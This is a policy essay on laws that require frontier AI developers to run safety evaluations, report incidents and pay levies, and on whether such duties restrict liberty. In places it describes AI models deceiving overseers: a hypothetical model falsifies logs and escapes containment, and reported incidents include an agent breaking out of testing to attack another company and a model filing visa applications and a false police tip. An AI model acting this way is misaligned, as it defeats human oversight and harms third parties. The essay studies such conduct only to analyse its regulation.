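# Mandatory Safety Evaluations, Incident Reports and Levies for AI Developers: When the State May Compel Them

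## The duties and the laws that impose them

A few governments now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Two American states will also charge these companies for the cost of oversight. The companies, called frontier developers, train AI models above a legal size threshold, which in American state law is 10^26 computing operations. The European Union legislated first, with its AI Act of 2024. California followed in September 2025, New York settled the final text of its law in March 2026, and Illinois enacted a third state law that July.

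People disagree about what such a law does to a company, as one case can show. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer finds that a model running inside the company's network has been altering the logs its human overseers rely on, and has used that cover to get out of its restricted environment. Nobody has been harmed, but the engineer's colleagues investigate and agree that the episode makes a catastrophe materially more likely than they had thought. From January 2027, New York law will give the company 72 hours to tell a state office.

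The company might prefer to wait until it has finished its investigation and fixed the fault, and to keep the story from competitors. On one view, the state has taken away a choice and needs the same sort of justification as for any other interference. On the other view, the company has lost very little. It may still train and sell models, and the state requires it only to pass on a warning that other people need and nobody else can give. On this second view, the report is a duty to cooperate, meaning an obligation to contribute information, access or a share of costs to a common effort while the main activity remains permitted.

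Some of this dispute is philosophical, but much of it depends on exactly what the laws require a company to do.

### What a developer does to comply

The duties come in three kinds: evaluation, reporting and payment.

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously. Staff first write down an ability that worries them and the threshold at which it becomes a concern, for example a model that could guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a pathogen. They then build safer tasks that stand in for the real activity, such as sets of expert questions, mock computer networks to break into, and long jobs that the model must finish alone with software tools. They run the model on these tasks many times, often on a version with its trained refusals weakened, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be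 able to answer it. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, specialists, sometimes from outside the company, look for dangerous abilities or behavior that the standard tests missed. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, tries to break them, and writes up the results.

An incident report is a much smaller object. California's reporting form has to cover four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. A competent lawyer could fill it in before lunch. The effort comes earlier. A company can only report what it notices, so it needs logs, monitoring, staff who read them, and somebody with the authority to decide that a strange event is a reportable incident, meaning one that a law obliges the developer to report. (California's term is "critical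 safety incident" and the EU's is "serious incident".)

The payment is a levy, a compulsory charge on a defined group to fund a purpose connected with that group. New York and Illinois will divide the running costs of their oversight among the largest developers.

None of these is, on its face, a release condition, meaning a rule that bars a company from releasing or using a model until it passes a test or gets approval. A developer in California that gets an alarming test result does not need a state official's permission to go ahead. However, California requires large developers to follow their own published safety rules, so the state can enforce a release condition that a developer wrote itself. If those rules promise never to release a model above a certain danger level without certain safeguards, releasing one without them breaks the law.

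### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), such a model may pose systemic risk because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the European market for other reasons. The amount of computing used in training serves as a rough proxy. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* gives the threshold as more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so Article 55 can apply to developers that are too small for those laws to cover.

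The provider must evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, according to the wording in DATUREX's *Art. 55 AI Act*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* lists the provider's other duties, which are to assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider must report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for this area, and to national authorities where appropriate. It may use an official code of practice to show that it complies.

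This is the most direct evaluation duty in the four laws. The Act requires the provider to evaluate and sets an external standard, the state of the art, against which a regulator could find an evaluation inadequate.

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is very broad, since it includes even a single death caused indirectly. But because the definition requires one of these results, it probably would not cover the model that falsified its logs and escaped on Monday morning, which has so far led to none of them.

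The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. A provider now risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission also has the power to restrict or recall a model.

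### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sorts companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards that total. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and is subject to most of the bill's duties.

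Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model. Smaller firms' transparency reports need only include a website address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and formats the model handles, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses.

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests for them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures its models against theft, responds to incidents, and manages the risk from models it uses only internally. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Roughly every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services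 a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses dangerous abilities and then to do what it described. It does not require any particular test, so the evaluation duty is about as demanding as the company's own document. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies do what they described, and will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

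The definition of a critical safety incident deserves a slow reading, because New York and Illinois copied it almost word for word. It covers four kinds of event:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), if somebody is killed or physically hurt as a result;
- harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has become reality;
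- loss of control over a frontier model, if this kills or injures somebody;
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its own developer to get around the company's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both the level of harm and one of these acts, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's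 SB 53* presents the casualty figure and the listed acts as if any one of them were enough.

The theft of a frontier model's complete weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. Nor is it one when an AI agent leaves its test environment through a badly configured setting without deceiving or injuring anyone, because loss of control counts only when it causes death or injury. Hiding activity from the company's monitors in ordinary use does count, even without injury, if the model does it in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is why the Monday-morning case is reportable. If the same model does the same thing in an exercise designed to elicit deception, the company does not have to report it to the state as an incident.

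So the deception clause is the only one that covers a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. These laws cover few events, which is relevant to the objection that they ask too much. Most of the definition concerns harm that has already happened, which is a problem for anyone who wants the laws to provide early warning. The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers has a slightly broader definition, under which a theft of model weights that damages property qualifies.

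The company has 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office reviews them and, from January 2027, will publish an anonymised annual summary. A company may correct or add to its report later, which makes the short deadline somewhat easier to meet.

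The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could incur it. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine for failing to report. New York and Illinois have the same gap.

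### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law on thresholds, frameworks and the definition of an incident.

New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, and it also starts differently. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company in California could perhaps argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigation was over. That argument looks much weaker in New York, where the test is what the facts would lead a reasonable person to believe.

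The reports go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which may also write rules, including additional reporting requirements. Before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement identifying itself and its main owners, and pay its share of the office's costs. This is technically a condition on operating, though a company can meet it with a form and a payment. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. The version the legislature first passed allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

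Illinois went furthest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same incident definition and penalties as New York, and the same deadline of 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The Act adds a new requirement that, from 2028, a large developer hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework and disclosure rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the company can require that they be read on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

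*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the first such audit requirement in any state. It partly answers the complaint about California, because someone outside the company will now check its compliance. But the auditors check companies against the companies' own standards, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains. An auditor who finds that a company has faithfully followed a weak framework would therefore have to report substantial compliance.

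| Law | Who is covered | What they owe | To whom | By when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (above 10^25 operations) | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Incidents "without undue delay"; duties apply since 2 August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
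| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); most duties only above $500 million revenue | Published framework, risk-assessment summaries, incident reports | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus an ownership statement and a share of costs | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027: incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
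| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | The public; emergency management agency; Attorney General | From 1 January 2027: incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk. From 2028: framework and audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a de facto national standard, on the grounds that the laws are substantially alike and that developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first reading seems right about the definitions, because a company can determine once whether an event is a critical safety incident and use that answer in all three states. The states do differ on deadlines and audits,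 but a company that meets the strictest rule will usually meet the others.

### How voluntary practice became law

The leading companies had already said they would do most of what these laws require. The California Legislature found that the major developers had "voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that "not all developers" were reporting in a way that was consistent and sufficient to protect the public. New York's legislature repeated the finding nearly verbatim. If the companies already do these things, the law adds little to their burden, but it also changes little, except for companies that were lagging and any that might be tempted to stop.

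California's first attempt, SB 1047, was tougher. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to have safety protocols in place before training, to undergo annual outside audits, and to report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put those recommendations into law and as the "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that legislators removed a yearly independent audit, which would have started in 2030, from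 an earlier version.

Of the provisions California dropped, New York and Illinois have since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has also adopted the audit. The shutdown requirement and the rules on what must happen before training have not come back elsewhere. The duties to describe, disclose and report have survived in every state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents this as a deliberate strategy of starting with structured transparency and gathering the evidence that any later regulation would need.

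The politicians behind the laws have made a similar case. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that government had responded to each of these "not by banning the technology and not by taking a hands-off approach" but with safeguards. The comparison is a little loose, since cars and aircraft have to meet safety standards set by someone other than the manufacturer, and the state AI laws contain very few such standards. But it does show that supporters want people to see these duties as a normal part of being in a risky business.

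### How rare binding duties are

Binding duties on model developers are hard to find outside Europe and these three states. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the primary legal texts of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, with the rest in guidance, strategy papers and similar documents, and no jurisdiction in the study except the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Where governments had reporting rules, they had mostly borrowed them from older regimes, so the duty fell on the hospital, bank or online platform using an AI system and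 not on the company that trained the model.

The study is a working paper with data as of 30 July 2026. Its sample excludes the United States and China by design, so it provides no evidence of what Chinese law requires. A fairly innocent explanation for part of the result is that a country with no frontier developer on its soil has less reason to write rules for one and less chance of enforcing them.

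Schwab and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of SB 53 with the EU Act. It found that neither law has a general duty to report near misses, a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, or a way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

The United States has no federal incident-reporting system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 16 September 2026). Some older laws cover particular cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about how safe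 its product is. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach, no effect on investors and no injured customer, may have no clear federal obligation to tell anyone. Members of Congress have been debating stronger controls since July 2026, when OpenAI said that its agents had escaped internal controls and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

State officials say they acted because of this gap. Governor JB Pritzker said as he signed the Illinois bill that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Capitol News Illinois. The White House has instead issued an executive order that aims to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reports. In case Congress does act, each of the three states' statutes includes a procedure for developers to satisfy the state's incident-reporting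 rule by complying with an equivalent federal one. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits.

### Steps for judging a duty

Whether a state may impose duties like these depends on several questions, including whether they are useful, whether they restrict liberty, and whether they are wrong. People often answer one of these questions with an argument that belongs to another. A reporting requirement can be useful and still restrict liberty, and it can restrict liberty without being wrong.

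A duty to hand over information may need a different defence from a licence, a tax or a product standard, so it makes sense to start by identifying the kind of obligation. Regulators and scholars do not all classify these laws in the same way. The next question is which freedom, if any, a company loses when it must disclose information, and whether it matters that the company may continue operating. Constitutions and courts also limit forced disclosure and inspection, regardless of how the philosophical questions are answered.

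If the duty burdens a liberty, it needs a positive justification. The usual one is that a developer who skips the work free-rides on the care that others take. This argument has well-known critics, and it has more to justify when the state demands money as well as information. Evidence also matters, because a duty meant to reveal information is hard to defend on that basis if it has revealed none. The burden must then be weighed against the benefit, and against whether a lighter measure would work as well. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US Congress, raises all of these questions.

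## How regulators and scholars classify the obligations

The name of a law does not settle what kind of duty it creates. SB 53's full title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but California can fine a large developer under it for breaking its own safety rules, which goes beyond transparency. In October 2026 White House officials told AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional", although no statute required it. A more reliable method is to ask five questions about each duty:

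- Does it require the developer to do something, or forbid something?
- Can the developer lawfully carry on with its main activity while it meets the duty?
- Who judges the result?
- What happens after a bad result?
- What happens if the developer refuses?

The distinction between requiring and forbidding depends partly on wording, because a drafter can rewrite "test every model" as "do not release an untested model". The practical difference is whether the main activity stays lawful until the company has complied. A company that must test within a month of release can sell the model while it tests, whereas one that must test before release has to wait, even if all its models pass.

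A developer that runs an honest test has done its duty even if it finds that its model can help someone make a pathogen. If the law penalises only skipping the test, the penalty gives developers no reason to avoid testing. But a bad result can still hurt the developer. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

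Here is how some of the existing duties come out:

| Duty | Require or forbid | Activity lawful meanwhile? | Who judges | After a bad result | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York incident report | Require | Yes | The company first, then the state | No automatic consequence | Penalty |
| California safety framework | Require, plus any bans the company wrote for itself | Yes, unless the framework rules it out | Mostly the company | Whatever the company promised to do | Penalty |
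| Illinois audit | Require | Yes | An independent auditor, using the company's own standards | Published summary, possible penalty | Penalty |
| New York ownership statement and share of costs | Require | No, the company must file and pay first | The state office | There is no test to fail | No right to operate a frontier model in the state |
| EU model evaluation | Require | Yes | The provider first, then the Commission | The provider must reduce the risk, and the Commission may restrict the model | Fine |

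The questions sort the duties by kind but don't measure how burdensome they are. New York's ownership statement is the only one of these duties that a company must meet before it may operate, but it is probably also the easiest to meet.

### Disclosure, management, prescription and licensing

Scholars of regulation use the term "disclosure rule" for a rule that requires a company to publish or hand over information and leaves the readers to decide how to respond. California's transparency reports are an example. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* describes the theory behind such rules, which is that investors and customers will abandon reckless companies and fear for their reputation will restrain the others, so the state need not intervene directly. The essay is sceptical, and notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008. That test is slightly unfair,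 since nobody knows how much worse the crash would have been without disclosure, but it shows that people can publish a great deal about a risk and still not act on it.

Management-based regulation reaches further into a company's internal operations. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, use the term for rules that direct firms to plan towards a public goal but let them choose how to reach it. Their case studies come from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. In the United States, for example, a seafood processor must identify where contamination could enter its production line, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records. Inspectors then check the plan and the records. The safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require have much the same structure, but they address dangerous AI capabilities instead of contamination.

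In an earlier working paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) described this approach as shifting "the locus of policy discretion" from the regulator to the regulated firm. But the government keeps a role as what Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call a "meta-regulator", which directs firms to regulate themselves and reserves the power to oversee whether their internal management is adequate. California has kept only part of that power, because it has little basis for penalising a developer that follows a weak framework.

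Prescriptive standards leave less to the company's discretion. Some specify the means, such as a requirement that every frontier model have a working shutdown mechanism. Others specify the result and let the company decide how to achieve it. For example, a rule could require that no released model give usable help with a nerve agent in more than one in 10,000 attempts, though no government has adopted such a rule.

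Under licensing, an activity is unlawful until an official permits it. No US federal or state law requires such a licence for frontier models, and President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI expressly rules out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The order invites developers to submit models for government testing before release. A Senate bill from Mark Warner, S.5061, would replace this invitation with a compulsory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports. A compulsory review is a licence only if the developer must wait for the agency's decision and the agency can refuse permission; otherwise it is closer to an inspection.

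Which type makes sense depends partly on what a regulator can observe. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules suit industries where firms differ too much for the government to prescribe one technique and where it cannot easily measure the outcome it cares about. Frontier AI fits the second condition well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts advising the state's governor, acknowledged that there was no rigorous science of AI evaluation. But Coglianese and Lazer also note that what counts as "good management" is ambiguous, and a regulator who cannot measure whether a model is safe will also struggle to judge whether a safety plan is good or only well written.

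### California's "trust but verify"

California calls its approach "trust but verify", a phrase from the report by Bommasani and colleagues, who did not argue for or against any particular bill. Under this approach, companies would publish information about their models according to clear standards, and whistleblowers, incident reports and legally protected outside evaluators would provide ways to check it.

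In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to implementing the idea. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. Under this approach, the state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain the power to verify their claims.

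The trusting half of this is easy to find in the statute, but the verifying half is thinner. Outside evaluation is optional, and a state official who doubts a published test result has no routine right to rerun the test. The Carnegie writers concede some of this. They want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The slogan is therefore better read as an aim than as a description of the law. (One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, has since moved to Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.)

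Stanford Law School's essay classifies California's SB 53 as a disclosure law, which requires companies to describe what they do but not to prove that it works. This is right about the transparency reports but understates the frameworks, which large developers must follow once they have written them. By comparison, an older Massachusetts law requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but does not require them to carry out the plan. SB 53 is stricter for large AI developers, at least when their frameworks contain substantive commitments.

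### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

California nearly adopted a different kind of rule. The final version of SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

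The bill let developers design their own safety tests and made the legality of a release depend on how much risk remained. Stanford Law School describes these provisions as a ban on deploying models that failed defined safety tests, which is stricter than what the bill required. The bill was not a licensing scheme either, since developers did not need an official's approval. The developer would have judged the risk first, and a court might have disagreed later, perhaps after the harm had occurred.

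Suppose a company finds that its new model gives substantial help with a biological weapon and that its safeguards fail half the time. SB 1047 would very likely have made it illegal to release the model. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment, but then allows release unless the company's own framework forbids it. California has thus moved from a standard that restricts release to a mixture of disclosure and management-based regulation.

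Governor Newsom's veto message objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, so it would cover a large model doing something harmless and miss a small one doing something dangerous. The message does not show that he objected to binding rules as such. SB 53 also selects models by the computing used to train them, but developers presumably find it more acceptable because it requires much less of those whose models it covers.

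### Cooperation and restriction in the EU

The European Union expressly imposes a duty to cooperate. Article 53(3) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including those without systemic risk, to "cooperate as necessary" with the Commission and national authorities in exercising their powers under the Act. Articles 91 to 93 set out powers that make this duty considerably more demanding than its wording suggests.

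Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if this information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

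Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider take steps to comply with the Act, or that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission may also request measures to reduce that risk. Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

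A provider can therefore begin by answering a letter requesting documents and end by taking its model off the market. The duty is cooperative at first, since the provider can keep selling the model while it gathers the documents, but it eventually becomes a restriction. The EU still differs from a licensing authority, because the provider does not need permission to launch and the Commission has to find a reason to intervene. Accurate quotations from the Act could support calling the whole scheme either "cooperation" or "control".

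### When a test decides whether a model is released

The same change can happen to a single test. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluation costs $5 million, the model will earn $200 million a month, and one model in ten fails and needs three months of repairs. If the law requires only that the company run the test and report the result, the duty costs about $5 million per model. If the law also bars the company from selling a failed model until it is repaired, the average cost rises to $65 million, even though the test is the same, because there is a one-in-ten chance of losing $600 million in sales.

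Making release depend on a test also changes the developer's incentives. Its staff can make a test hard without hurting the company if the test only produces information, but when $600 million depends on passing, they have a reason to choose easier tasks or to stop looking for problems once the model has passed. A government that attaches a release condition to a company's own tests may soon have to control how the company designs them, which would bring the requirement closer to licensing.

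There is nevertheless a good case for release conditions. A report that a model can help with a pathogen does little for people who cannot protect themselves from that pathogen. Some releases are also irreversible, since nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. And a company that wants to delay a release may fear that its competitors will not, but a rule binding all of them would remove that worry. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called the June executive order a step in the right direction but said that voluntary frameworks "are not enough". CGTN (2026) quotes him as saying that the government needs the power to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

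A power to block a model is milder than a licensing requirement, because the model is lawful unless the government acts. How much milder depends on what officials have to prove. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the department would first have to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to show for a model that nobody has used yet. The FRONTIER Act's emergency suspension powers also belong in this category.

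Supporters of release conditions do not always mention that these conditions miss incidents that happen before release, as some of the worst known incidents of 2026 did. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a testing environment, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). A rule about what a company may sell would not have stopped it, but rules on internal use or on monitoring and containment during testing might have.

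A test can decide something only if someone is trusted to run it. One developer's policy blueprint relies on private assessors, a profession that barely exists. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) responds that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. The claim about independence seems right, but speed would depend on whether the government could hire enough qualified assessors.

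### Private certification as an alternative

Dean Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. A developer could choose whether to join. If it did, and met a heightened standard of care, it would gain protection from tort liability, meaning liability to pay compensation for harm, when customers misuse its models. Several bodies could compete, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. (Ball has since joined OpenAI.)

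A developer that refuses certification can stay in business and remains liable under ordinary law, as before. Judged by the five questions, the scheme is therefore the least coercive of the serious proposals. It would also let people try several sets of standards before the state commits to one.

If developers can choose among competing certifiers, a certifier can win business by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did with mortgage securities before 2008. Ball recognises this danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards, chiefly government oversight of the certifiers. But the government would then need enough expertise to recognise a bad certifier, and its supposed lack of expertise was part of the reason for using private certifiers.

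The reward Ball proposes, an exemption from liability for misuse by customers, is also a problem for anyone who relies on liability to keep developers careful. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as what would give a developer's other obligations consequences. Ball's exemption would not obviously help a company whose agent attacked somebody without any customer telling it to. It is therefore a weak incentive to join for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and it leaves any existing liability for them in place. How much liability exists is uncertain. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents.

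### A demand without a statute

The federal government has meanwhile been trying to obtain incident reports without legislation. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

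Ten days later, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, stated that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. They were responding to Anthropic's report to the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website during testing, and to another incident involving a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement applies to all AI companies, whether or not they signed the accord, and calls disclosure "a critical national security obligation".

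In form, this is a duty to cooperate, because it requires an act without outlawing the business. But the statement does not define "incident", so read literally, it covers far more than the state laws do. For instance, the visa applications would probably not count as a critical safety incident in New York, because they injured nobody and there is no sign that the model deceived its developer.

The statement also does not define when "immediately" begins. The model sent the Philadelphia tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October, according to Hoefer. That is fairly prompt measured from detection but very late measured from the event.

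Refusal is the hardest part to classify. Curi and colleagues note that the task force left enforcement and penalties unclear. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", effectively conceding that it is not legally binding. Even so, a company's lawyers would hesitate to advise ignoring the demand. The task force's leaders include the director of national intelligence, a senior Pentagon official and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies under existing laws. These leaders also warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated".

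Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted a charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, giving it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting system, but did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. Hoefer explains that the guidance covers any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected, and that it has a separate category for near misses. This voluntary guidance contains the best definition of a near miss in American policy.

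On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Illinois will not require an audit until 2028, so the informal accord is at least a year faster.

That speed leaves a company unable to know its position. When the European Commission demands information under Article 91, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines, and the provider can challenge the demand in court. The White House's demand comes with none of this. The company may be free to refuse, or refusing may cost it more than any statutory fine would have. Judged only by its written penalties, this duty would be the lightest of them all, though a company that depends on federal contracts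 might rank it as the heaviest.

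## Whether a duty to act restricts a developer's liberty

The dispute over whether a company loses any freedom when it must report a model that falsified its logs is a version of an older argument among philosophers, usually about witnesses and bystanders. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill set a strict limit on the power of the state, then listed things that the state may still force people to do.

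### The acts that Mill would compel

Mill's limit, which later writers call the harm principle, is that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is never a sufficient reason. Mill applied this limit to social pressure as well as legal penalties, so an official's demand has to meet the same test even if no statute authorizes it.

A few paragraphs later he names some "positive acts for the benefit of others" that the state may rightfully compel. These include giving evidence in court, contributing a fair share to the country's defence or to other joint work needed by the society that protects the person, and performing certain acts of rescue, such as saving a life.

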